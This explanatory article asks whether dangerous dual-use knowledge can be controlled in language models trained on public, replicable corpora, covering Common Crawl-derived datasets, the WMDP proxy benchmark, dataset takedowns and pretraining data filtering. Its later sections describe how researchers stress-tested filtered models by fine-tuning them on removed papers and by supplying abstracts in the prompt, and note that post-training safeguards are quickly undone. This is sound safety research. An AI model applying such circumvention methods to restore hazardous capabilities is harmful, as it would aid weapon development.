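# Can dangerous knowledge in AI models be controlled when anyone can copy the training corpus?

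## What is a replicable corpus, and what would it mean to control a model's knowledge?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this, and learns most of the facts it can state, from an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the public web. Some of that writing covers virology, chemistry or computer security and contains dual-use knowledge, which can serve both legitimate work and serious harm. In 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

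One way to control dangerous knowledge is to keep it out of models or remove it after training. But much of the text that models learn from is in archives anyone can download. If a company removes documents from its own training data, someone else can still train a different model on them. How much control the company has left depends partly on technical factors and partly on who else is training models.

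### How text becomes knowledge

Pretraining is the first stage of building a model. Software splits the training text, called the pretraining corpus, into trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide to language models for researchers in other fields, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 different tokens. At each position in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it.

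The program adjusts the model's weights, also called parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them, that set the strength of the connections between simple processing units. A model doesn't store facts separately, so whatever it can recall about the capital of Peru lies in the same weights as its grammar. Researchers are therefore still working out how to delete a fact from a finished model, although deleting a page from a corpus is routine programming.

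Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of text. Companies use it to turn a raw text-completer into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune the model for their own purposes. The cheaper methods train only a small set of added numbers and leave the original weights unchanged. Fine-tuning an existing leading system costs a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop one from scratch.

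How often a fact appears in training affects whether a model retains it. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained copies of OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data, and resumed pretraining with invented passages added, such as one about the fortieth government of Mars. Each time a passage appeared, the probability of the right words jumped, then fell back over the following steps. When a passage appeared ten times, the gains accumulated faster than they decayed. Chang and colleagues suggest that models do badly on obscure facts partly because a fact that appears too rarely fades before its next appearance.

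Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how a model's recall of a fact rises with exposure to it. They wrote 2,048 invented facts into many short documents, mixed these into the pretraining text of small models, and then tested the models with four-option questions. A typical question asks what Arqous, a made-up spice, comes from (celery stalks). Accuracy rose from 34% on facts that never appeared in training to 96%, climbing steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levelling off near 1,000. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports the same tendency in a real corpus, OLMo's, where the frequency of a fact strongly predicts whether the model recalls it.

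Wording also affects what a model learns, though the evidence is less consistent. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports experiments on synthetic data in which models recalled a fact only when the training data stated it in varied ways, not when it repeated a single template. Chang and colleagues found that verbatim repeats gave larger immediate gains than paraphrases but also faster forgetting, so the two ended up about equal.

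This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a model to be ignorant of a subject. A filter that misses an occasional document can still work, since a model learns little from a handful of exposures. But the curve is steepest at its low end, so a model could learn a good deal from a filter that lets dozens of passages through. The experiments also used fairly small models and isolated facts. In Chang and colleagues' runs, a model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion, so a much larger model may need fewer mentions than these figures suggest.

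### Three degrees of openness

A corpus is replicable if an outsider can download it whole, or can rebuild it from public sources and published instructions.

Some corpora are publicly available to download. The research institute AI2 released Dolma, the three-trillion-token corpus behind its first OLMo models. Of that corpus, 85.3% is web text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of web pages. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained their models on a public web corpus, then released the data, the models and their filtering code. Gaber and colleagues also took their English, Arabic and Russian text from public collections.

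In other cases a developer might publish only a recipe, meaning a list of sources and the code that cleans them. An outsider with access to Common Crawl and enough computing power could run the same steps and should produce something close to the original corpus. Withholding the finished corpus would then do little more than delay the outsider.

Most commercial corpora are secret. Barolo explains that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually disclose a cutoff date, a rough size or the main sources, but keep the detailed composition private. Secrecy is also normal for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that most of the leading models that people call "open source" come without their datasets or training pipeline. Outsiders can't copy such a corpus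 exactly, but they don't need to in order to acquire a particular piece of knowledge, because these corpora draw heavily on the same public web. Secrecy protects the precise mixture and any private or licensed additions, but does very little to hide a fact that is widely published online.

A developer can offer open weights without an open corpus, or the reverse. Other people can use open weights to alter an existing model, and an open corpus to build a new one.

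### Four places to intervene

Someone can intervene at four points between when a person first writes knowledge down and when a user gets it from a chatbot.

1. The data's publication. Authors, journals and the owners of databases decide whether a text becomes public in the first place.
2. The corpus. A developer can remove selected text before training, which is data filtering.
3. The trained weights. A developer can alter a finished model so that it no longer shows selected knowledge, which is unlearning. Training a model to refuse certain requests also acts on the weights, but it leaves the knowledge where it was.
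4. The model in use. A company that runs a model on its own computers can screen requests and answers, and can limit the in-context information, meaning text that a user or a search tool gives the model while it is running.

Releasing the weights removes the fourth point on this list, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without screening. Further training can also reverse much of what the developer did at the third point. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot undo that decision. This explains why so much of the research on filtering concerns open-weight models, where decisions made before training matter more.

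Common safeguards mostly suppress knowledge that the model still has, and users keep finding prompts that get around them. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language post by the research group behind the filtering experiments, argues for leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model instead. A model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomb-maker even if it never refuses. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the ignorance is real, that it lasts, and that the user has no other way to give the model the missing knowledge.

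### One model, or any model

"Controlling dangerous knowledge in AI models" can mean two different things, and a good solution to one may be useless for the other.

The narrower task is to control what one model knows. A developer can attempt this alone, because it chooses the corpus, trains and tests the model, and can decline to release it if the tests go badly.

The wider task is to control what any model anywhere could be trained to know, and no single developer has much power over that. It would require that the dangerous text be unavailable to everyone, that every capable developer leave it out, or that people who would misuse a useful model remain unable to train one. A replicable corpus makes this task harder than it makes the narrower one, because filtering one copy leaves the others unchanged.

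A perfect filter at one company would thus complete the narrower task for that company's model but do little for the wider one. Keeping a new dataset unpublished limits every future developer, including those who would never have agreed to filter, but it removes nothing from existing models.

For now, the expense of training provides some control over who can turn a copied corpus into a model, though how much is debatable. Gaber and colleagues, a group drawn mainly from universities, pretrained a 360-million-parameter model in 24 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour) and a 7-billion-parameter model in 12,000 to 15,000, both on public web text. A funded laboratory could afford to do the same. EleutherAI adds that falling chip prices and better software are opening pretraining to researchers outside the big companies, which helps science but makes dangerous knowledge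 harder to control. However, models of this size are far behind the leading systems, and being able to train one does not make it useful to a would-be attacker. The protection that expense provides therefore depends largely on how capable a model has to be before its knowledge adds to the danger, and on how fast the price of that capability falls.

Fine-tuning links the two tasks. If the text that a developer filtered out is still public, someone can fine-tune the filtered model on it for far less than it would cost to train a new model from scratch. A public corpus therefore also threatens control over what a single open-weight model knows.

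### Testing by proxy

To find out whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge, someone has to ask it questions. A public test of weapon-making knowledge would include an answer key, which could help people build weapons. Companies and governments run private tests, but outsiders cannot use those to compare methods of control. Researchers therefore use a proxy benchmark, which tests harmless knowledge closely related to the dangerous kind. Because the material is not hazardous, they can publish their data and results fairly freely, as EleutherAI did.

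The benchmark that recurs throughout this research is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, spent more than $200,000 on it. Academics and technical consultants wrote questions about knowledge that is a precursor to the hazardous kind, a neighbour of it, or a component. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, the team threw out those that specialists flagged as sensitive, and lawyers helped to check the rest against US export controls. As published, *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, gives the split: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. (Another version of the benchmark paper counts 4,157, so totals vary in the literature.)

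Each question has four options, and the model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. Blind guessing earns 25% on average. In Li and colleagues' tests, Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 65.5% on the biology part and 42.9% on cybersecurity. If a model knows some share of the answers and guesses evenly among the four options for the rest, a score of 65.5% corresponds to knowing about 54% of the material, since 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.25 ≈ 0.655. On 1,273 questions, a pure guesser would score between about 22.6% and 27.4% 95% of the time, so differences of a point or two near 25% are not meaningful.

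Real models do not guess evenly among the options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, which takes no knowledge of biology. They responded with two stricter versions. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other, with 1,076 questions, has the model rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. Gaber and colleagues' experiment suggests the same problem, since models scored 34% on invented facts that they could not have learned. A filtered model that scores 35% on the original test may therefore know nothing about the subject.

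Li and colleagues interpret low and high scores on their benchmark differently. In their view, a model that scores near chance probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Their best evidence for the first claim comes from 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This gives some support to the claim that scores on the public questions track knowledge of more sensitive facts, but the evidence covers only one subject and two models, and the withheld questions were written through the same process and in the same format. It doesn't show whether either set measures practical skill.

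O'Brien and colleagues state that the test does not directly measure a model's capability for biological harm, which may depend on interpreting images and using software tools as well as on recall. An attacker would also need materials and equipment, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it difficult to assess how far these barriers still hold people back. The test is also an imperfect measure of recall, because a model can keep knowledge in its weights that its multiple-choice answers do not reveal. A model that does lack a fact may still use it well once someone pastes it into the prompt. The same 25% score could reflect ignorance that might delay an attacker by only ten minutes, because the missing fact is one web search away, or ignorance that might end the attempt, because the fact takes years of training to find and understand.

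## How much of the corpus can anyone copy, and can copies be withdrawn?

Anyone can download one of several pretraining corpora for free. Most of them derive from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008. The archive now exceeds 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) and, by Common Crawl's count, holds more than 300 billion pages. Common Crawl releases a new crawl about once a month. The August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages, and about a third of the addresses had never appeared in an earlier crawl (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*).

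The raw pages of the August crawl come to nearly 400 terabytes, but the compressed plain-text version is only about 6, which makes the text easier to copy than the full size suggests. Amazon hosts the archive free of charge. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has a second copy and an index that lets users find particular pages without downloading the rest.

Common Crawl, sometimes described as a copy of the internet, holds only part of the web. Baack (2024) interviewed the nonprofit's staff for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, and they don't regard the archive as even a representative sample. The crawler prioritizes pages close to the well-linked core of the web, so an obscure specialist site is less likely to be included. Even so, a Mozilla Foundation study that Common Crawl cites found that at least 64% of 47 language models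 published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of the archive. It supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed the first ChatGPT.

### From raw crawl to training text

The raw archive is full of menus, error messages, spam and abuse, so developers filter it before training or use a version that somebody else has filtered.

Hugging Face's *FineWeb* describes how the company built the corpus of that name. The team started from 96 web crawls. Software extracted the main text of each page, then discarded pages that came from blocklisted sites, were not in English or looked like junk, which left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-identical documents within each crawl cut this to 20 trillion, and further quality rules cut it to 15 trillion. Hugging Face released the text in 2024 with the code for processing it, so outsiders can download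 FineWeb or rebuild it.

Hugging Face kept pages in FineWeb that were repeated across crawls. It had first tried removing duplicates across all the crawls at once, but only 4 trillion tokens survived, and models trained on a sample of them did hardly any better than models trained on text with all its duplicates. As a result, a page that stayed online for a decade could appear in FineWeb dozens of times. If a filter for dangerous knowledge misses that page, it probably misses every copy, and the model may see a fact often enough to retain it. But a filter that catches one copy should catch the others too.

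FineWeb consists of English web pages. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a companion corpus made from PDF files, which are only about 0.6% of the crawl but tend to be long, dense documents such as reports and manuals. NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* explains that the company returned to the same archive because earlier teams had discarded about 90% of the text in pursuit of quality, leaving too little for the longest training runs. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* is the collection from which the institute drew training text for its Olmo 3 models, and the exact training mixture is a separate download.

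Common Corpus overlaps less with the other corpora. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) included only text that is out of copyright or under an open licence, much of it from libraries, governments and scientific archives. They found that fewer than 2% of the pages from the thousand largest sites in FineWeb overlapped with their collection. They also point out that web crawls mostly pick up the abstracts of scientific papers, whereas their collection concentrates on whole PDFs.

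| Corpus | Publisher | Current size | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Common Crawl | More than 10 petabytes | Raw web pages since 2008 |
| FineWeb | Hugging Face | 18.5 trillion tokens (15 trillion at release) | English web pages |
| FinePDFs | Hugging Face | More than 3 trillion tokens | PDFs in over 1,000 languages |
| Nemotron-CC | NVIDIA | 6.3 trillion tokens | English web pages, plus machine-written text |
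| Dolma 3 pool | Ai2 | More than 9 trillion tokens | Web pages, academic papers, code |
| Common Corpus | Langlais and colleagues | 2 trillion tokens | Public-domain and openly licensed text |

Adding up the rows would overstate the total, because FineWeb, FinePDFs, Nemotron-CC and much of the Dolma 3 pool all draw on Common Crawl and must share a lot of text. But a single row is already on the scale that commercial developers use. Langlais and colleagues report that DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 trained on between 14 and 36 trillion tokens.

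### What outsiders cannot copy

The leading companies also train on text that outsiders can't download. Some of it is ordinary web text that they collect with their own crawlers. Baack lists Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that have them. Companies also license archives from publishers, and some train on their users' conversations. They are so secretive that it is hard to tell how much either source adds. NVIDIA points out that outsiders know little about what was in the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama models.

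Even unusually open companies withhold some of their training data. NVIDIA released 6.6 trillion tokens for its Nemotron Nano 2 models, which it called "the majority" of the pretraining data. A newer model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, trained on more than 20 trillion tokens, which NVIDIA describes as a mixture of automatically collected, manually collected and synthetic text.

Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. It makes up 1.9 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, nearly a third of the total. NVIDIA's software rephrased poor-quality pages to remove noise and errors, and produced new variants of good ones. NVIDIA published the result, but a company that generates text for its own models doesn't need to publish it.

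Within the private part of a corpus, rephrased text probably adds few new facts, since its facts come from the original pages or from a model that learned from similar pages. But it states the same facts in more ways, which helped models recall them in the *Facts in Stats* experiments. Licensed textbooks, paywalled journals and a company's own laboratory records could add more dangerous knowledge, because they may contain technical detail that the open web lacks. If so, a developer limits that knowledge more by leaving them out of training than by leaving out a web page, because nobody else can put them back.

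### Disks are cheap and chips are not

The original FineWeb takes up 44 terabytes. Hugging Face lists the current edition, which covers crawls up to June 2025, at about 50 terabytes, which would fit on two or three of the largest hard drives on sale. Training a model on it costs more than the drives, and the price depends almost entirely on the size of the model and how much of the text it trains on.

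Suppose someone wants to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the scale of O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments. That much FineWeb text occupies about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The standard estimate of the computation is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two for making the prediction and four for working out how to adjust the weights:

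6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (550 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

An H100, an NVIDIA chip that many cloud companies rent out, can in theory perform about 990 trillion of these operations a second. At 40% utilisation, which is realistic for a well-run job, the training takes about 16,000 hours of chip time. On 64 chips, it would take ten or eleven days.

The rental price on 28 November was $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so the run would cost about $47,000. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones, which would put the cost at $44,000 or $56,000.

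A real project would cost more than its final training run, because it would also need staff, trial runs and an allowance for mistakes. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A newcomer can skip part of this work by copying methods that already work. Hugging Face, for example, has published its processing code and the results of the many small training runs it used to choose between methods.

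Frontier models cost far more to train. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, which put the most expensive training run at hundreds of millions of dollars. That is roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023 and several thousand times the cost of the $47,000 example. An older Epoch AI forecast had the largest runs passing $1 billion by 2027. Total spending is higher still, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter. Epoch AI describes a model that takes 10²³ operations to train as "well below the frontier", and the $47,000 example needs less than a quarter of that.

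The text on the disks accounts for very little of this gap. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the original corpus has enough text to train a model of more than 500 billion parameters, under a common rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and data. Training a 500-billion-parameter model on all 15 trillion tokens would take about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost $93 million at $2.95 an hour and the same utilisation. The same few hard drives can therefore supply the text for a $47,000 training run or a $93 million one.

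Once data is no longer scarce, what remains scarce is large-scale computing power, people who know how to use it, and whatever private data adds. A modestly funded group can train a small model on any public text, but it cannot train a leading one. To work with a more capable model than it can train itself, it has to start from an open-weight model that somebody else paid to train.

### Recalling a released corpus

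Publishers have withdrawn datasets several times, but in the best-known cases the reason was not that the text could help someone build a weapon. Langlais and colleagues list some of these withdrawals, mostly to complain about their effect on open research.

Developers trained image generators on LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of captioned images. Researchers showed that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. The nonprofit LAION, which published the dataset, took it down in 2023 and released a new version in 2024 after removing the links to suspected material.

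Books3 was a large collection of pirated books inside The Pile, the training corpus that EleutherAI released in 2020. The original file was removed in 2023 because of a copyright notice, after many models had already trained on it. MATH, a widely used test of competition mathematics problems, was removed from Hugging Face after another copyright notice. In the Netherlands, complaints about a corpus called Gigacorpus led the developer of the language model GEITje to withdraw the model.

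In each of these cases someone removed an official copy, which does not affect copies that other people have already downloaded. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) traced the use of face- and person-recognition datasets through nearly 1,000 papers. The creators of two of the datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had withdrawn them in 2019, but researchers went on using both through surviving copies and derived datasets. Those were image collections used by academics, so the finding may not carry over exactly to a corpus of many terabytes such as FineWeb, which fewer people have room to store.

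Hyak, the University of Washington's research computing service, has published instructions for putting FineWeb-Edu, an 8-terabyte educational subset of FineWeb, on its own cluster. It is normal for a university to keep a local copy, which is faster to use and makes results easier to reproduce. If Hugging Face deleted the dataset, such local copies would remain.

Langlais and colleagues object to takedowns because they make earlier research impossible to replicate. Takedowns can have this effect even though withdrawn datasets stay in use. A careful laboratory will stop using a dataset once the official copy has gone and the legal position is doubtful, while someone with fewer scruples will find another copy. Withdrawal therefore mostly affects the people who were least likely to misuse the data.

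The LAION withdrawal probably worked better than most, for two reasons. Possessing the illegal images is a serious crime in most countries, which gives anyone with an old copy a strong motive to delete it, and the cleaned version gave researchers something to use instead. A cleaned text corpus could also give researchers a replacement, but a legal motive to delete old copies would be much harder to create, because it is generally legal to own a copy of a published virology paper.

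### Removal from an archive built to be permanent

Common Crawl is the hardest of these collections to correct. It describes its raw files as "append-only and immutable once written", which means it adds new files but does not edit old ones. In November 2025 the journalist Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that news articles were still in the archive after their publishers had asked Common Crawl to remove them.

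Common Crawl chooses to leave its old files unchanged, and with good reason, since researchers need to know that a 2016 crawl still contains what it contained in 2016. It could in principle withdraw those files or replace them with edited ones. But, like LAION, it could not withdraw or change other people's copies, including every corpus already derived from the files.

Derived corpora are easier to change. In January 2025 Hugging Face removed certain sites from FineWeb after receiving a cease-and-desist notice, according to a one-line entry in the dataset's version history. The same page lists previous versions as still available but doesn't specify whether they include the removed sites. Keeping old versions is good for science because researchers can repeat an experiment on exactly the same text, but it makes dangerous material harder to withdraw. A publisher who wanted to withdraw such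 material would have to deliberately stop keeping old versions that contain it.

Removing a site also leaves any copies of its text on other sites. A serious attempt to delete a document would have to look for copies from mirrors and aggregators too, which are common on the web. Hugging Face's method for removing duplicates suggests how well this might work. It reduces each document to a set of short numerical fingerprints, computed from overlapping five-word sequences, and treats two documents as duplicates if enough fingerprints agree. With Hugging Face's settings, the chance of a match is 98.8% for documents that are 85% similar, 77% at 75% similarity and 56% at 70%. The method would find nearly all lightly edited copies but would usually miss a good paraphrase, which would share few five-word sequences with the original. Nemotron-CC contains a great many machine-written paraphrases, so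 deleting an original page from a corpus like it could leave the page's facts behind in other words.

A publisher can record who downloads its data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release*, the successor to Nemotron-CC, requires users to log in and share their contact details before they download it. If NVIDIA later found something dangerous in the corpus, it could ask those users to delete their copies. It would have no technical means of forcing them to, and it would have no list of people who had received the data from someone else. Still, asking every known holder takes little effort and seems likely to achieve more than quietly taking the dataset down.

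### Why cleaning a popular corpus still helps

Old copies do less harm if few people use them, and developers' habits help somewhat. Baack found that developers repeatedly reuse a handful of filtered versions of Common Crawl, especially C4, which Google made from a single crawl in 2019, and Pile-CC, the web portion of The Pile. Llama 1's training data still included C4 four years after C4's release.

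Convenience is part of the reason, since filtering a web archive takes thousands of processors. Developers also want to compare their models with earlier ones. BigScience, a research collaboration that built a multilingual model in 2021 and 2022, included a filtered Common Crawl dataset in its own corpus partly because leaving it out would have made those comparisons doubtful.

As a result, one team's decisions can affect many models it has nothing to do with. For example, C4's creators dropped every page containing a word from a public list of obscenities. The list was aimed at pornography, but Baack notes that it also removed innocuous text from LGBTQ communities. Every later developer who used C4 unmodified inherited this gap. A careful filter for hazardous biology in the next popular corpus could likewise reach developers who would never have built one themselves, and its mistakes would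 spread with it.

Competition between corpora also helps. In Hugging Face's tests, models trained on FineWeb did better than models trained on C4, The Pile and several other public corpora. A developer who wants the best results has a reason to move to the newest corpus, whatever it leaves out, so an uncleaned copy from five years ago gradually becomes less attractive for general training. But if cleaning noticeably hurt performance, developers would have a reason to keep using the uncleaned copy.

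Cleaning popular corpora has clear limits. The companies with the strongest models run their own crawlers, so a change to a public corpus may not affect them. Hugging Face and NVIDIA both went back to Common Crawl's archive to build their corpora, so a new corpus can easily bring back text that an older one had removed. Cleaning also relies on developers using the popular corpora by default, and someone who specifically wants the removed text has no reason to use the cleaned version. It is therefore a decent way to reduce how many models know something dangerous by accident, but it offers much less protection against someone deliberately training a model to know it.

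### Blocking the crawlers

Website owners can also publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated crawlers should not visit. Common Crawl's crawler obeys these files, but other crawlers can ignore them, so some sites add technical barriers or forbid crawling in their terms of service.

Many sites now block or restrict crawlers. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found that 5% of the text in C4 came from sites that had since fully blocked crawlers, and 45% came from sites whose terms of service now restricted them. The best-maintained and most important sources were more likely than others to have done so. But anyone can still download C4, which dates from 2019 and includes the text from those sites. Changing robots.txt today affects only future crawls, not the existing ones, which go back to 2008.

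The effect on new crawls is harder to measure. Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 2.61 billion pages on 47 million hosts. The August 2026 crawl had 18% fewer pages and about 14% fewer hosts. Blocking might explain some of the fall, but Common Crawl gives no cause, and two crawls are too few to establish a trend. The August crawl still added 0.7 billion new addresses.

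Even widespread blocking may do little to reduce what models learn. Common Crawl points to a 2025 study which found that obeying robots.txt opt-outs made almost no difference to the general knowledge that models acquired. Common Crawl has an interest in this result, as its own crawler obeys the opt-outs, but the finding is plausible because the same well-known facts appear on thousands of sites, some of which will always be open. The study is weaker evidence about specialised knowledge, which may appear on only a few sites. If those sites block crawlers, a model might well miss it. Blocking also harms people who have nothing to do with AI. Langlais and colleagues say that it degrades search engines and hampers researchers who study the web, and that even projects devoted to free knowledge have put up barriers under pressure from AI crawlers.

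Some text does disappear from the public record, usually because no archive kept a complete copy. Until March 2025, Common Crawl cut off files at about one megabyte (the limit is now five), which left a quarter of the PDFs in one early 2023 crawl incomplete. To build FinePDFs, Hugging Face tried to download 303 million cut-off files again from their original addresses. It recovered only 162 million, and the success rate fell sharply for older crawls. Unless another archive has complete copies, a developer starting now can get only the first megabyte of each file that Hugging Face could not recover.

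The text of the files that Hugging Face did recover can now be part of a public corpus that anyone can copy, and it will survive there even if the original sites close. An owner who wants to keep a document out of future corpora has to act before the first crawler reaches it.

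## What does filtering before training achieve?

A developer cannot remove a document from other people's copies of a public corpus, but it can leave the document out of its own copy before training. Three groups have published detailed experiments on what this achieves. All three found that filtering reduced their models' knowledge of the chosen subject without much harm to anything else. The effect ranged from a drop of three percentage points on a test to a model that could hardly write a true sentence about medicine. Some of that variation comes from the filters, and a lot comes from how the groups measured the result.

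### How a filter works

A web corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, and a large language model would need a lot of compute to read them all. Developers can instead filter in stages. The first stage, which takes little compute, searches each document for words that suggest the unwanted subject and keeps most documents in the corpus. The rest go to a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a document is to be about that subject. The filter removes every document that scores above a threshold the developer picks.

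Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents, of which 100 explain something dangerous. A filter removes 150 documents, and 90 of them are dangerous. Its recall, the share of the dangerous documents that it catches, is 90%. Its precision, the share of the removed documents that are dangerous, is 90 out of 150, or 60%. If the developer lowers the threshold for removal, the filter might remove 490 documents, including 98 of the dangerous ones. Recall rises to 98% and precision falls to 20%, because catching eight more dangerous documents meant removing another 332 harmless ones.

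The harmless documents that a filter for dangerous virology removes by mistake will mostly be about other virology, such as lectures and news about vaccines. A filter with low precision therefore deprives the model of knowledge that doctors and students want.

O'Brien and colleagues accepted low precision in exchange for high recall. They had a language model list 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject, and flagged any document that contained at least two. This flagged about 8% of the web pages. In tests, the filter caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, with a precision of 58% on one test set and 44% on another.

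Precision was probably much lower on the real corpus, because more than a third of the documents in each test set were about the target subject, a far larger share than on the web. Removing every web page that the list flagged cut 8.42% of the corpus. When O'Brien and colleagues ran their classifier over the flagged pages and removed only those it scored above 50%, they cut 0.94%. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight in nine of the pages that the list flagged were harmless.

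### Training a model to be ignorant of biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens were web pages. The last 50 billion were a richer mixture with many more scientific papers, as is common at the end of training. The "strong" filter used the word list alone and removed 8.42% of documents from the first phase and 9.36% from the second. The "weak" filter worked the same way in the first phase, but in the second it kept documents that the word list flagged and the classifier cleared, so it removed 4.96%. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

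Even the most thorough version of the filter needed only 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training a model. Half of those operations went on generating documents to train the classifier, a step that another developer could skip by reusing the classifier. Filtering took a larger share of chip time, presumably because much of the work used the chips inefficiently. It occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,900 chip-hours, which is nearly a fifth of the roughly 15,600 needed for a training run. That is still a modest amount of computing, and several models can share one filtered corpus.

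The results for the strong filter were:

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 25% |
| WMDP biology, without the guessable questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| WMDP biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| General knowledge and reasoning, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | varies |

On the cloze version, in which questions were rated separately, the filtered model did no better than chance. This is the best evidence that the filter worked, because this version is harder to answer using shortcuts. On the multiple-choice version, it still scored ten points above chance, even without the guessable questions. It may have kept some real knowledge or found subtler shortcuts.

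Filtering also had little room to lower the cloze score, because the unfiltered model scored only 36.3%, 11 points above chance. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model passed 50% on the full test, while popular open-weight models of about the same size scored between 61% and 72%. A filter for one of those models would have had to keep out more knowledge.

Any loss of general ability was too small to measure with confidence. The strong filter lowered the average score by half a point, with most of the loss on a broad exam called MMLU. The weak filter raised the average by nearly two points, to 57.9%. Most of that gain came from finishing sentences from novels, a skill that removing biology papers is unlikely to improve, so differences of this size are probably due to chance or to the text that replaced the removed documents.

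The filtered models very likely scored low in biology because they lacked the knowledge, not because the filter had removed text in the format of exam questions and left them bad at tests. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model extra practice on almost 100,000 multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

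### Attacks on the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach their filtered models the subject they had filtered out. They fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about it, in two passes totaling 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. The safeguards developers usually add after pretraining tend to fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning for the whole run, more than ten times as long as the best of those safeguards.

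The filtered models also remained stable when fine-tuned on harmless text. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, which can accidentally undo a safeguard. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on Wikipedia articles, their scores on the biology questions didn't change. The same fine-tuning quickly disabled circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of a subject.

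The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* quotes Casper, one of the two lead researchers, as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiment can't support a claim that strong, because the attack took only 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100 at current rental prices. The paper itself says that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands.

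O'Brien and colleagues put more hope in the scarcity of good training material. WMDP was expensive to build, and a collection of truly hazardous text might need rarer expertise. This argument is reasonable for knowledge that is scattered or hard to recognise, but weaker for text that a filter has removed from a public corpus. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents their filter removed, but the corpus those documents came from is still public.

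Putting the information in the prompt was much easier than retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract. A filtered model still learns to read scientific English and reason about what it reads, which the filter was not meant to prevent.

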